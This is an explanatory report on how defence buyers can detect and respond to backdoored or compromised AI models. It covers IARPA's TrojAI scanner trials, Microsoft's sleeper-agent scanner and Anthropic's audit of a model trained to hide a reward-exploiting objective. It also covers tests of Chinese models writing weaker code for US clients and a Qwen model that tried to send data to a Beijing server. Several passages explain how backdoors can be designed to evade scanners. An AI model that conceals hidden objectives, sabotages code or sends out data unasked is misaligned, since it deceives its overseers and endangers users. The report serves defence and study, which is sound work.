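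If the model file or its loading script contained malicious code, removing the model is not enough. *「OpenAI公式」だと思ったら…… 24万DLを突破した“人気AIコード”の正体* (田渕, 2026) reports HiddenLayer's advice to treat any Windows machine that ran the fake Privacy Filter's scripts as compromised and to change its credentials. 黃 recommends that people who ran the Mir2k command disconnect the computer, reinstall its operating system and change their passwords from a different, clean device. On a developer's machine, the credentials at risk also include those for cloud accounts, code repositories and AI services, as the security firm Corgea (2026) notes about the LiteLLM attack.

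Restoring an earlier version requires a copy from before the compromise and independent proof that it is unchanged. LiteLLM could offer both after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff report that the company found no sign of compromise in its last 20 versions and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that work. LiteLLM published hashes for the releases it had audited so users could check that their copies matched.

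That approach works for weights only when investigators can date the change. If someone swapped the drone's model during an update in June, the May version should be safe, provided the ministry recorded its hash at the time. If the backdoor came from the base model, every earlier version may contain it. Reviewers cannot read through each version's weights the way they could search 20 LiteLLM releases for known malicious code.

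Malware attached to a model file is easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that malspark's tool, gguf-radar, can produce a cleaned copy of a GGUF file that keeps the original weights. This would remove a program like the one in the Mir2k files, but not a backdoor in the weights.

Retraining is the most thorough option if the developer starts again with new weights or with a base model unrelated to the suspect one. The developer also needs trustworthy data and a training system that the attacker cannot reach. Fine-tuning the suspect model does not meet these conditions, but it may reduce the risk while the developer prepares a replacement, especially if a filter also rejects suspicious inputs. The unit should still treat the model as compromised during that time.

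The suspect model should not be used to train its replacement. Developers often save money by training a new model on an older one's outputs, but *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that this can pass on unsafe habits. In one test, new models chose to delete things 35.5% of the time after learning from a model with that habit, up from 1.2% before. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The test measured a general tendency, not a response to a trigger, so it shows a risk of inheriting unsafe behaviour but does not measure how often a backdoor would pass to a new model.

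A ministry that holds its own labelled images could probably retrain the drone's small recogniser from scratch. Most ministries could not do the same for a large language model, and would depend on the supplier having kept clean data and an uncompromised model to start from.

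## Why do tests and scanners miss hidden behaviour?

A buyer who receives a finished model can test its answers or search its weights for signs of tampering. Testing fails when the test inputs don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Searching the weights doesn't require knowing the trigger, and the best scanners have done well in large controlled trials. But the scanners in those trials had usually been trained on similar models, and about half of the test models contained backdoors, a far higher share than a buyer should expect.

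### Why thousands of passed tests prove little

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of the drone's test pictures and the backdoor works every time, the chance that none of n randomly chosen pictures sets off the backdoor is (1 − p)^n. If one picture in 10,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and the tester needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If one picture in a million contains it, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

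An attacker can choose a marker that doesn't yet exist in any picture the ministry owns. No number of tests on those pictures will then reveal the backdoor. Once the drone is in service, the enemy can paint the marker on all its tanks.

The formula also assumes that the tester recognises the failure. A method for recognising failures that is right 95% of the time makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 tests, so a single triggered failure would be hard to distinguish from those mistakes.

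Guessing the trigger is no easier with text. BERT, an older language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers.

### How TrojAI tested scanners

IARPA designed its TrojAI programme around the problem of a procurement office that must decide whether to trust a model built by an outside company. Research teams wrote scanners, programs that examined a model and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor. The evaluators built 19,264 models for the trials and planted backdoors in roughly half. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

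In a typical round, the evaluators published one set of labelled models for teams to develop their scanners on and kept other sets secret. Each team sent its finished scanner to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it on the secret models without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that teams could have inspected the test models by hand if they had received them, and the programme wanted scanners that worked without human help.

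The main measure eventually became AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A buyer cannot tell from the AUC what suspicion score should raise an alarm, or how many of the alarms would be false.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. The scanner summarises each layer of the network with figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A classifier, which is a second model trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored, then uses these figures to estimate the probability that the suspect model is backdoored.

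A backdoor can leave traces in a model's weights because it has to push many kinds of input towards the attacker's chosen answer. Researchers at UC San Diego found that this can produce unusually large positive weights in the part of the last layer responsible for that answer. A simple outlier test can sometimes detect these weights.

Two networks can behave identically even if their neurons are in a different order, which makes their weights hard to compare. To get around this, one team sorted each layer's weights by size. On one set of classifiers for handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards the position of each weight, and on a set of street-scene classifiers it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

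The method is fast. In one round on malware detectors, a scanner checked the whole set in about ten minutes. The method also works better when the buyer has the original model that the supplier fine-tuned, because the scanner can then examine just the differences between the two models.

A ministry might be able to train its own reference models for a small recogniser. In an experiment with simple networks that sorted pictures of clothing, a scanner trained on just 20 models reached an AUC above 0.95. It also worked on a trigger it had not seen in training. Those networks had only three or five layers, so the result may not hold for the drone's recogniser. Training 20 large language models would also be expensive.

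Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model has hidden behaviour. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so a supplier who denied the problem could reasonably ask for better evidence.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can supply that evidence because it tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. On the drone's recogniser, a basic version would work as follows:

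1. The scanner chooses two classes, such as tank and ambulance, and takes some ordinary pictures of tanks.
2. It adds a patch to the pictures and measures how far the model's answers move towards "ambulance".
3. It repeatedly adjusts the patch in whichever direction moves the answers further, until the model classifies most of the tanks as ambulances.
4. It repeats the search for other pairs of classes and compares the patches. An unusually small patch that works on nearly every picture suggests a planted trigger.

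This takes much more computing than weight analysis. A recogniser with 100 classes has 9,900 possible pairs, counting tank to ambulance separately from ambulance to tank. A method called K-Arm concentrated on the most promising classes, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners.

Models that locate several objects in one picture are even harder to scan. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the TrojAI rules allowed ten minutes. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, a scanner that narrows the search enough to finish in a few hundred seconds.

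A scanner can't change a word by a tiny amount the way it can change a colour in an image, so some TrojAI scanners began with a mathematical blend of every word in the vocabulary and gradually narrowed it to the most likely trigger words. One of these, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. It looked for words that each model was unusually sensitive to and did not need to recover the exact trigger.

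Trigger inversion usually relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time. Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade this kind of scanner, and researchers in the programme demonstrated one that did so and remained effective.

### Results by round

| Round | Task of the models | Secret test models | Best AUC, weight analysis | Best AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
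| Four rounds, June 2020 to February 2021 | Classify pictures | 100 to 288 per round | Not listed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Locate objects in pictures | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classify pictures | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Locate objects in pictures | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Answer questions about a text | 240 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| November 2023 | Detect malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
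| February 2024 | Detect malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 | Not listed | 1.00 |

These are the highest scores Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods. The teams and their training material varied, so the scores are not a strict comparison of the two families. The trigger-inversion column also includes some methods that did not reconstruct a trigger.

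Neither method was reliably better. Weight analysis did well in September 2022, but its score fell to 0.75 five months later, when the evaluators used more varied data and model designs. Both methods struggled with the network-traffic models even though these were small by modern standards, so model size alone does not determine how hard a backdoor is to find.

### From small image models to language models

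Larger models generally give an attacker more room to hide a backdoor, because many tiny weight changes can add up to the same effect as a few large changes in a small network. One team kept the data and the type of trigger fixed, and found that a classifier trained to detect backdoors from a model's weights became less accurate as the models grew. The team advised caution because it had compared different model designs, and because larger models give the classifier more measurements to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely.

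The perfect score on language models appears to contradict this trend, but the TrojAI report's executive summary calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

The language-model round was a narrower test than the score suggests, with only 12 secret models. If six contained backdoors, a scanner that misses 39% of such backdoors on average would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. The planted behaviour was also unusually regular, because the trigger was a random sentence and the model answered with a fixed piece of text.

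BAIT, one of the two scanners with a perfect score, used that regularity to search for the attacker's answer rather than the trigger. It tried each word in the vocabulary as a possible first word of that answer and checked whether the model then continued with the same sentence, with high confidence, after many unrelated prompts. On a larger collection of 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the same task.

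BAIT would have no single sentence to find if a backdoor inserted a different security flaw into each program. Its results are therefore good evidence that it can detect backdoors with fixed answers, but weak evidence that it would find backdoors in the coding agents and intelligence assistants a ministry might buy.

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger in text the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which describes the scanner, reports that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests whether they produce the unusual internal signals and outputs associated with a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the company wanted a method that assumed nothing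 about the trigger or the planted behaviour, since a buyer would know neither.

Approximate versions of a trigger can activate some backdoors, which gives the scanner more chances to find one. This also increases p in the testing formula, because the tester doesn't need the exact phrase. An attacker can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, as happened unintentionally in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

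Microsoft's backdoor scanner would fill a gap in the procurement of outside models, as AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* suggests, but only for some buyers. OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* notes that the scanner needs the model files and works best on backdoors that give the same output each time. A ministry that reaches a supplier's model only over the internet could not run it. The scanner may also find little when an attacker has edited the weights directly, since the model would not have memorised any poisoned examples.

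### Scanners that learned the test

A scanner can do well by learning quirks of the models it was trained on instead of general signs of a backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators checked for this by running scanners built for each of three successive image rounds on models from the other two. The scanners that a team from the chip designer ARM and UC San Diego built for the third round did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's scanners for the fourth round also did well on the second and reasonably well on the third, so broader scanners were possible.

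Some early scanners for the fourth round did much better on the published models than on the secret ones. One team's next version did worse on the published models and better on the secret ones, which suggests it had stopped memorising examples and begun to learn something more general. Scores on the two secret sets were similar, so the teams had probably not learned the answers from repeated submissions.

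Scanners sometimes work under new conditions. One that examined game-playing agents scored 0.99 in its original game and 0.98 in a varied version without further adjustment. But moving a method from images to language usually required substantial redesign.

The trials also covered only a tiny part of what an attacker could try. For the February 2021 image round, the evaluators counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they controlled, such as the type of model and trigger, but could analyse only about 300 models. A supplier that advertises a scanner's TrojAI score should therefore have to show how the scanner performs on models like the buyer's.

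### Vulnerabilities that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Any image model has inputs that fool it, and a scanner that searches hard enough may find one in a clean model. For example, a patch that resembles a red cross might make the drone's recogniser classify a tank as an ambulance, because ambulances carry red crosses. This kind of weakness is called a natural trojan. It works like a backdoor, although no attacker put it there.

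ODSCAN found that success rate alone could not separate real triggers from patches that fool a clean model by accident. In some clean models, an accidental patch worked more than half of the time. When the scanner searched for a real trigger, it often recovered only an imperfect copy, which worked between 50% and 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checked how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

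Another tool, Ex-Ray, compares the suspicious patch with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the patch relies mostly on those features, as the red cross would, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check made three existing scanners 2% to 41% more accurate. But the check could miss a planted trigger that an attacker had made to look like a natural feature.

The evaluators tried to make their clean models as accurate and as resistant to accidental triggers as they reasonably could. This made the trials fairer, but ordinary commercial models may have more natural weaknesses and so cause scanners to raise more false alarms.

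An alarm caused by a natural trojan is not evidence of tampering, but the supplier should still fix the weakness before an enemy finds it.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 contain backdoors, and the scanner detects 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct.

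The scanner passes the other 94,915 models, ten of which are backdoored. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model contains a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

A scanner that gave only yes-or-no answers with these error rates would have an AUC of 0.925, about the same as the best trigger-inversion results in the early image rounds. But a much larger share of its alarms would be false for a buyer than in a trial, because backdoors are much rarer among the buyer's models.

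| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, roughly as in TrojAI | 95% | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | About 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | About 1 in 9,500 |

Nobody knows the real share, so the last two rows are illustrations. But a ministry that scanned 40 clean models would expect about two false alarms, so it should decide beforehand how to investigate them. Rejecting a supplier after a single alarm would usually be a mistake.

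A second scanner could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, two alarms on the same model would be right about 24% of the time. But the scanners may share some mistakes, because both could flag the same natural trojan. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check, then confirming its findings with trigger inversion, which at least gives investigators a candidate trigger to test.

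The value of a pass depends on whether the 90% detection rate applies to the attacker's method. An attacker who can obtain the scanner may keep changing the backdoor until the scanner passes it, and a pass would then barely change the odds that a backdoor is present.

### What auditors can find with more access

Human investigators can follow up clues that an automatic scanner would ignore. Anthropic tested how well they do this in a blind audit, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

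The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated systems that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about supposed flaws in these systems, and it learned to exploit them even when this made its answers worse, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

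| Audit teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's answers, its weights and its training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One team | The model's answers only | Did not find it |

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and examined its internal signals. The data was especially revealing because it included invented documents that described the judges' supposed flaws. An auditor who noticed chocolate in odd places in the model's answers could search the data for an explanation, whereas the fourth team had only the answers.

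The audit exercise is evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams are too few to measure how much it helps. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it's unclear which mattered more. All four teams also knew they were in an audit exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than a ministry's staff would have during a routine inspection.

The task was also easier in one respect than finding a triggered backdoor, because the model's objective affected many ordinary conversations and auditors could observe the effects without a secret phrase. If the drone's recogniser fails only when a particular marker is in view, its everyday answers may contain no clue. An auditor with the training pictures could look for the marker there, but would face the sampling problem already described for poisoned data.

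A ministry that can only send questions to a supplier's model is in the same position as the fourth team. Whether it can get more access depends mainly on the contract it signed.

### Testing the system that will be used

Some demonstrated backdoors work only after a developer adapts the model, or only on particular hardware. The ministry therefore needs to test the final weights on the drone's own processor. It should use the software and settings that the drone will use in service, and repeat the tests after each update.

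Compressing the weights to fit the drone's processor can also make a scanner's results less reliable. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can change the pattern of weights in ways that hide a backdoor or resemble one. The buyer should ideally scan the weights before and after compression, because an alarm on only the compressed file could come from the compression itself and would need investigation.

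Changes to a model's design are easier to check. TrojAI did not test backdoors that an attacker builds into the design, partly because a buyer can compare it with the published one and ask the supplier to explain any difference. This comparison does not cover the weights or the chip.

### Telling error from tampering

A harmful output does not by itself show that anyone tampered with the model. A hostile state might well want to cause a mistake like the false intelligence report that almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship, but language models often produce convincing falsehoods without any tampering.

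Investigators of such a case would first need to find out where the false statement came from. It might have been in the documents that the model read, or an analyst might have misread a correct answer. If the model invented the statement, investigators could run the same request many times with the same model and settings. Ordinary inventions often change from one run to the next and also appear in answers to similar requests about other ships.

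If the error recurs, investigators can remove parts of the input one at a time. An error that disappears when one irrelevant phrase is removed is suspicious, although a natural trojan could behave the same way. Running the request on an independently trained model may also help. If both models make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be misleading source material or a shared weakness than tampering with one supplier's weights, unless both models learned from the same poisoned data.

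Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the model. Investigators might find a weights file whose hash no longer matches the supplier's record, a login by someone with no reason to use the system, or a group of training examples that link one odd phrase to the same false answer. Without such evidence, they may be able to show that the model is unsafe but not that someone sabotaged it.

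Failures elsewhere in a military system can also look like a fault in its AI, and a scan of the model's weights would not find them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers the investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets at the time. The article cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: staff had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and military systems did not share information with each other.

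## Is a supplier's origin or conduct good ground for excluding its models?

A defence buyer who can't reliably detect hidden behaviour may exclude the supplier instead. The US government has excluded suppliers on two grounds. In 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, largely because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. The same year the Pentagon excluded the American company Anthropic, which had refused to allow two military uses of its models.

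A model's developer controls its training, so it has a better chance of planting a backdoor than any outsider. If a hostile government can compel the developer to cooperate, a ministry can reasonably refuse that developer's models for sensitive work without proof of tampering. Published tests of Chinese models provide some evidence of weak or biased code but none of a planted backdoor. The case against Anthropic grew out of an open disagreement about a contract, so it is mainly about whether a supplier will deliver what the military wants.

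### Booz Allen's tests of Chinese coding models

For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the US government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. Each model received a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer writes in advance) and then a task, such as building a console for managing staff accounts. In the main comparison, one version of the system prompt described only a helpful assistant that generates code, and the other added the words "for a United States federal agency".

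| Model (developer) | Change in vulnerability score for the US agency | Refusals of tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The refusals come from a separate set of imaginary US government tasks, such as building a reporting platform for Chinese dissidents.

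Booz Allen concludes that Chinese models generally produced less secure code and recommends banning them from government work. But the ban would exclude Kimi, a Chinese model that had the lowest vulnerability score of the five tested, including the American one (Help Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, 2026).

The figures are also less precise than they look. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, of which the team scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and gives no error ranges. The team repeated each test up to 15 times. If the main comparison used only the console task, as Help Net Security's description suggests, each model wrote at most 15 programs for each version of the prompt. In a sample that small, a 5% rise could easily be chance, while a 130% rise is harder to dismiss, although a few very bad programs could account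 for much of it.

The testers also tried prompts that named a Chinese government agency, a US bank, a restaurant and a football fan club, but Booz Allen did not publish vulnerability scores for these. Those scores would help show whether Qwen writes worse code for the US government in particular or for any official client. A model might, for example, write a longer program for a government agency, which would create more opportunities for mistakes.

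The appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks and accepted matching tasks about Russia "in all cases", which can't be true if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the China-related tasks.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, objected that the prompts were unnatural. Booz Allen's appendix partly supports him. There the team explains that real coding tools describe the user in several sentences instead of one added phrase. The team used longer descriptions in other experiments, but the 130% figure comes from the short version.

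Booz Allen can defend the short version on the ground that it changed only the client, not the task. The longer descriptions are harder to compare because the one for a US defence contractor includes an instruction to meet military security standards, while the neutral one contains no security guidance. Any difference might come from that instruction. An unnatural prompt can still reveal a real tendency, but it doesn't show how often that tendency would affect a developer's everyday work.

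OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classifies Booz Allen's findings as an AI incident. They are better described as a demonstration, because Booz Allen did not identify any real system that contained the flawed code. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it used its publication to advertise its ability to evaluate foreign models.

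### Other tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

The security firm CrowdStrike had reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 similarly wrote more vulnerable code when its prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. When the prompt mentioned none of these subjects, 19% of its programs had vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet.

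In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to AI models, compared the code that Qwen3-Coder wrote for US and Chinese clients. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. The gap is 11 percentage points, and most of the applications written for the Chinese contractor were hackable too.

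A model writes different code each time, so anyone who repeats this test needs a large sample. If the model treated both clients alike, a gap of 11 points would still appear about one time in ten with 100 applications for each client, but less than one time in a thousand with 500 for each.

Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. This is useful evidence about the cause, but Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the remedy. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November.

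The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for different weaknesses in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models.

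CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek's models were easier for anyone to misuse, including attackers with no connection to China. Booz Allen and Hirundo tried to measure whether the models treat American users worse, which CAISI's results do not cover.

### Backdoor, political training or a flawed test

A gap in code quality between clients has three plausible explanations. A developer may have planted it, political training may have caused it by accident, or the test may have created a difference that would not appear in normal use.

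| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the published tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | One trigger repeatedly produces flaws that suit an attacker, and the training data links the trigger to those flaws | Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code and had no proof of intent |
| Side effect of political training | Code gets worse across many politically sensitive subjects, and improves when someone removes the political training | CrowdStrike's and Hirundo's results fit this explanation |
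| Flaw in the test | The gap disappears with natural prompts, larger samples or programs of equal length | Booz Allen's published results do not rule this out |

CrowdStrike favours the second explanation. It suggests, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that DeepSeek's political training may have unintentionally taught the model to associate terms such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. That association could affect the code the model writes for Uyghur organisations. CrowdStrike adds that other companies' models may react similarly to their own trigger words.

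When a tester asked a MiniMax model for air-defence software, its recorded reasoning referred to a rule against helping with military work. It still wrote the program, but with more flaws than usual and six references to software packages that did not exist. The rule covered all military work, not just work for the United States, so a Western model with a similar rule might also write worse code for a defence ministry.

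Claude's result also shows that a difference in code security between clients is not in itself evidence of sabotage. Claude, an American model, wrote more secure code for the US agency, possibly because its training data associates government work with strict standards.

Hirundo's modification is the closest anyone has come to distinguishing a backdoor from the effects of political training. But removing the political training changed the weights, which could also have disabled a backdoor. Alibaba's training data and internal records would provide better evidence, but outsiders have neither. A careful saboteur could plant varied flaws that looked like ordinary mistakes, so the lack of an obvious pattern does not rule out a backdoor.

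In another test, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked a newer Qwen model only to write a rule for catching malicious downloads, but the model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the behaviour probably came from training. If Alibaba had trained the model on exercises that stored files on its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to send files there by habit. Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, blocked the upload with ordinary network restrictions. A defence buyer should use such restrictions with any model, because an accidental upload can expose secret data as easily as a deliberate one.

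If a model writes worse code for people like a buyer's staff, the buyer can reject it without knowing the cause. But that is a reason to reject that particular model, and it applies equally to an American model with the same fault. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reports that 38% of the code generated by 18 models was vulnerable in tests by the security firm Veracode. The two best models, both American, failed 27% of the time. A ministry that bans Chinese models therefore still has to check the code its approved models write.

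These results also give little information about models used for other tasks. A drone's image recogniser, for example, receives pictures without any description of its client. If the ministry were considering a Chinese base model for it, Booz Allen's tests would not show whether that model contained a backdoor.

### Which bans cover defence, and which copies they reach

The clearest US ban on a Chinese AI company does not cover the military. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude suppliers that pose a risk. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the order does not apply to national security systems or to purchases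 by the Department of Defense and intelligence agencies.

The Pentagon's network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency, began blocking access to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Booz Allen describes a broader Pentagon ban on the use of Chinese models on government systems by employees and contractors.

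A ban based on who developed a model should still cover DeepSeek's weights when someone moves them to an American server. It is less clear whether such a ban covers a model that another company has fine-tuned from those weights. The DHS order explicitly includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A defence ministry that wants to exclude derived models should write an equally explicit rule. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers.

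The reasons for the DHS order apply more to some of these products than to others. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists data storage in China, the Chinese authorities' power to demand access to that data, and vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency can avoid these problems by running downloaded weights on its own isolated server. DHS also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would remain a concern on any server, but the research it cited on this point examined the app, not the weights.

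The DHS order also leaves out Qwen3-Coder, the model with the worst results. Qwen3-Coder did much worse than DeepSeek V4-Pro in Booz Allen's main comparison, and it was the model in which Hirundo found its gap. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so a civilian agency could comply fully and continue to use Qwen.

A defence contractor could also use a Chinese-derived model without knowing it. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that country-of-origin labels can hide the older models from which a product is derived. Luria writes that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model. He gives the example of Cursor, an American code editor with a model built on Moonshot's Kimi. A ban on Chinese-derived models can work only if suppliers disclose each model's ancestry and someone checks what they disclose.

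### The designation of Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. It later sought permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

After negotiations failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

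| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |

The government argued that Anthropic could alter its model before or during military operations. Anthropic denied that it could interfere with a model already in military use, and the government dropped that part of its argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

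Published accounts of the two cases describe no allegation that Anthropic had secretly altered a model. The government's case concerned what the company might do, along with refusals the military already knew about. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the department that one possible operation would break the company's terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited.

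The California court ruled first, in March, when Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under § 3252. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces her finding that the government had not given Anthropic notice or considered less intrusive measures, as Congress requires. Outside parties, including Microsoft, filed briefs in the litigation. Lin noted that many of them had warned of wider harm to the public, including less open discussion of AI safety.

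In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation of Anthropic was unlawful and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result partly because it interpreted a different law. FASCSA defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided this definition does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority believed Anthropic's training methods could restrict military operations even if the company had no access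 to the model afterwards. The judges also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

The appeals court did not dispute the California court's finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's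 Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the two rulings leave contractors with different obligations under the two laws. The California injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still use FASCSA to exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. Mondaq advises that contractors need to remove those products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) also recommends checking for indirect uses, since a contractor may have to certify that it does not use the products.

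### Whether a supplier's restrictions make it a security risk

A military has good reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. If an intelligence assistant stopped working during an operation, the unit would suffer whether the cause was sabotage or company policy.

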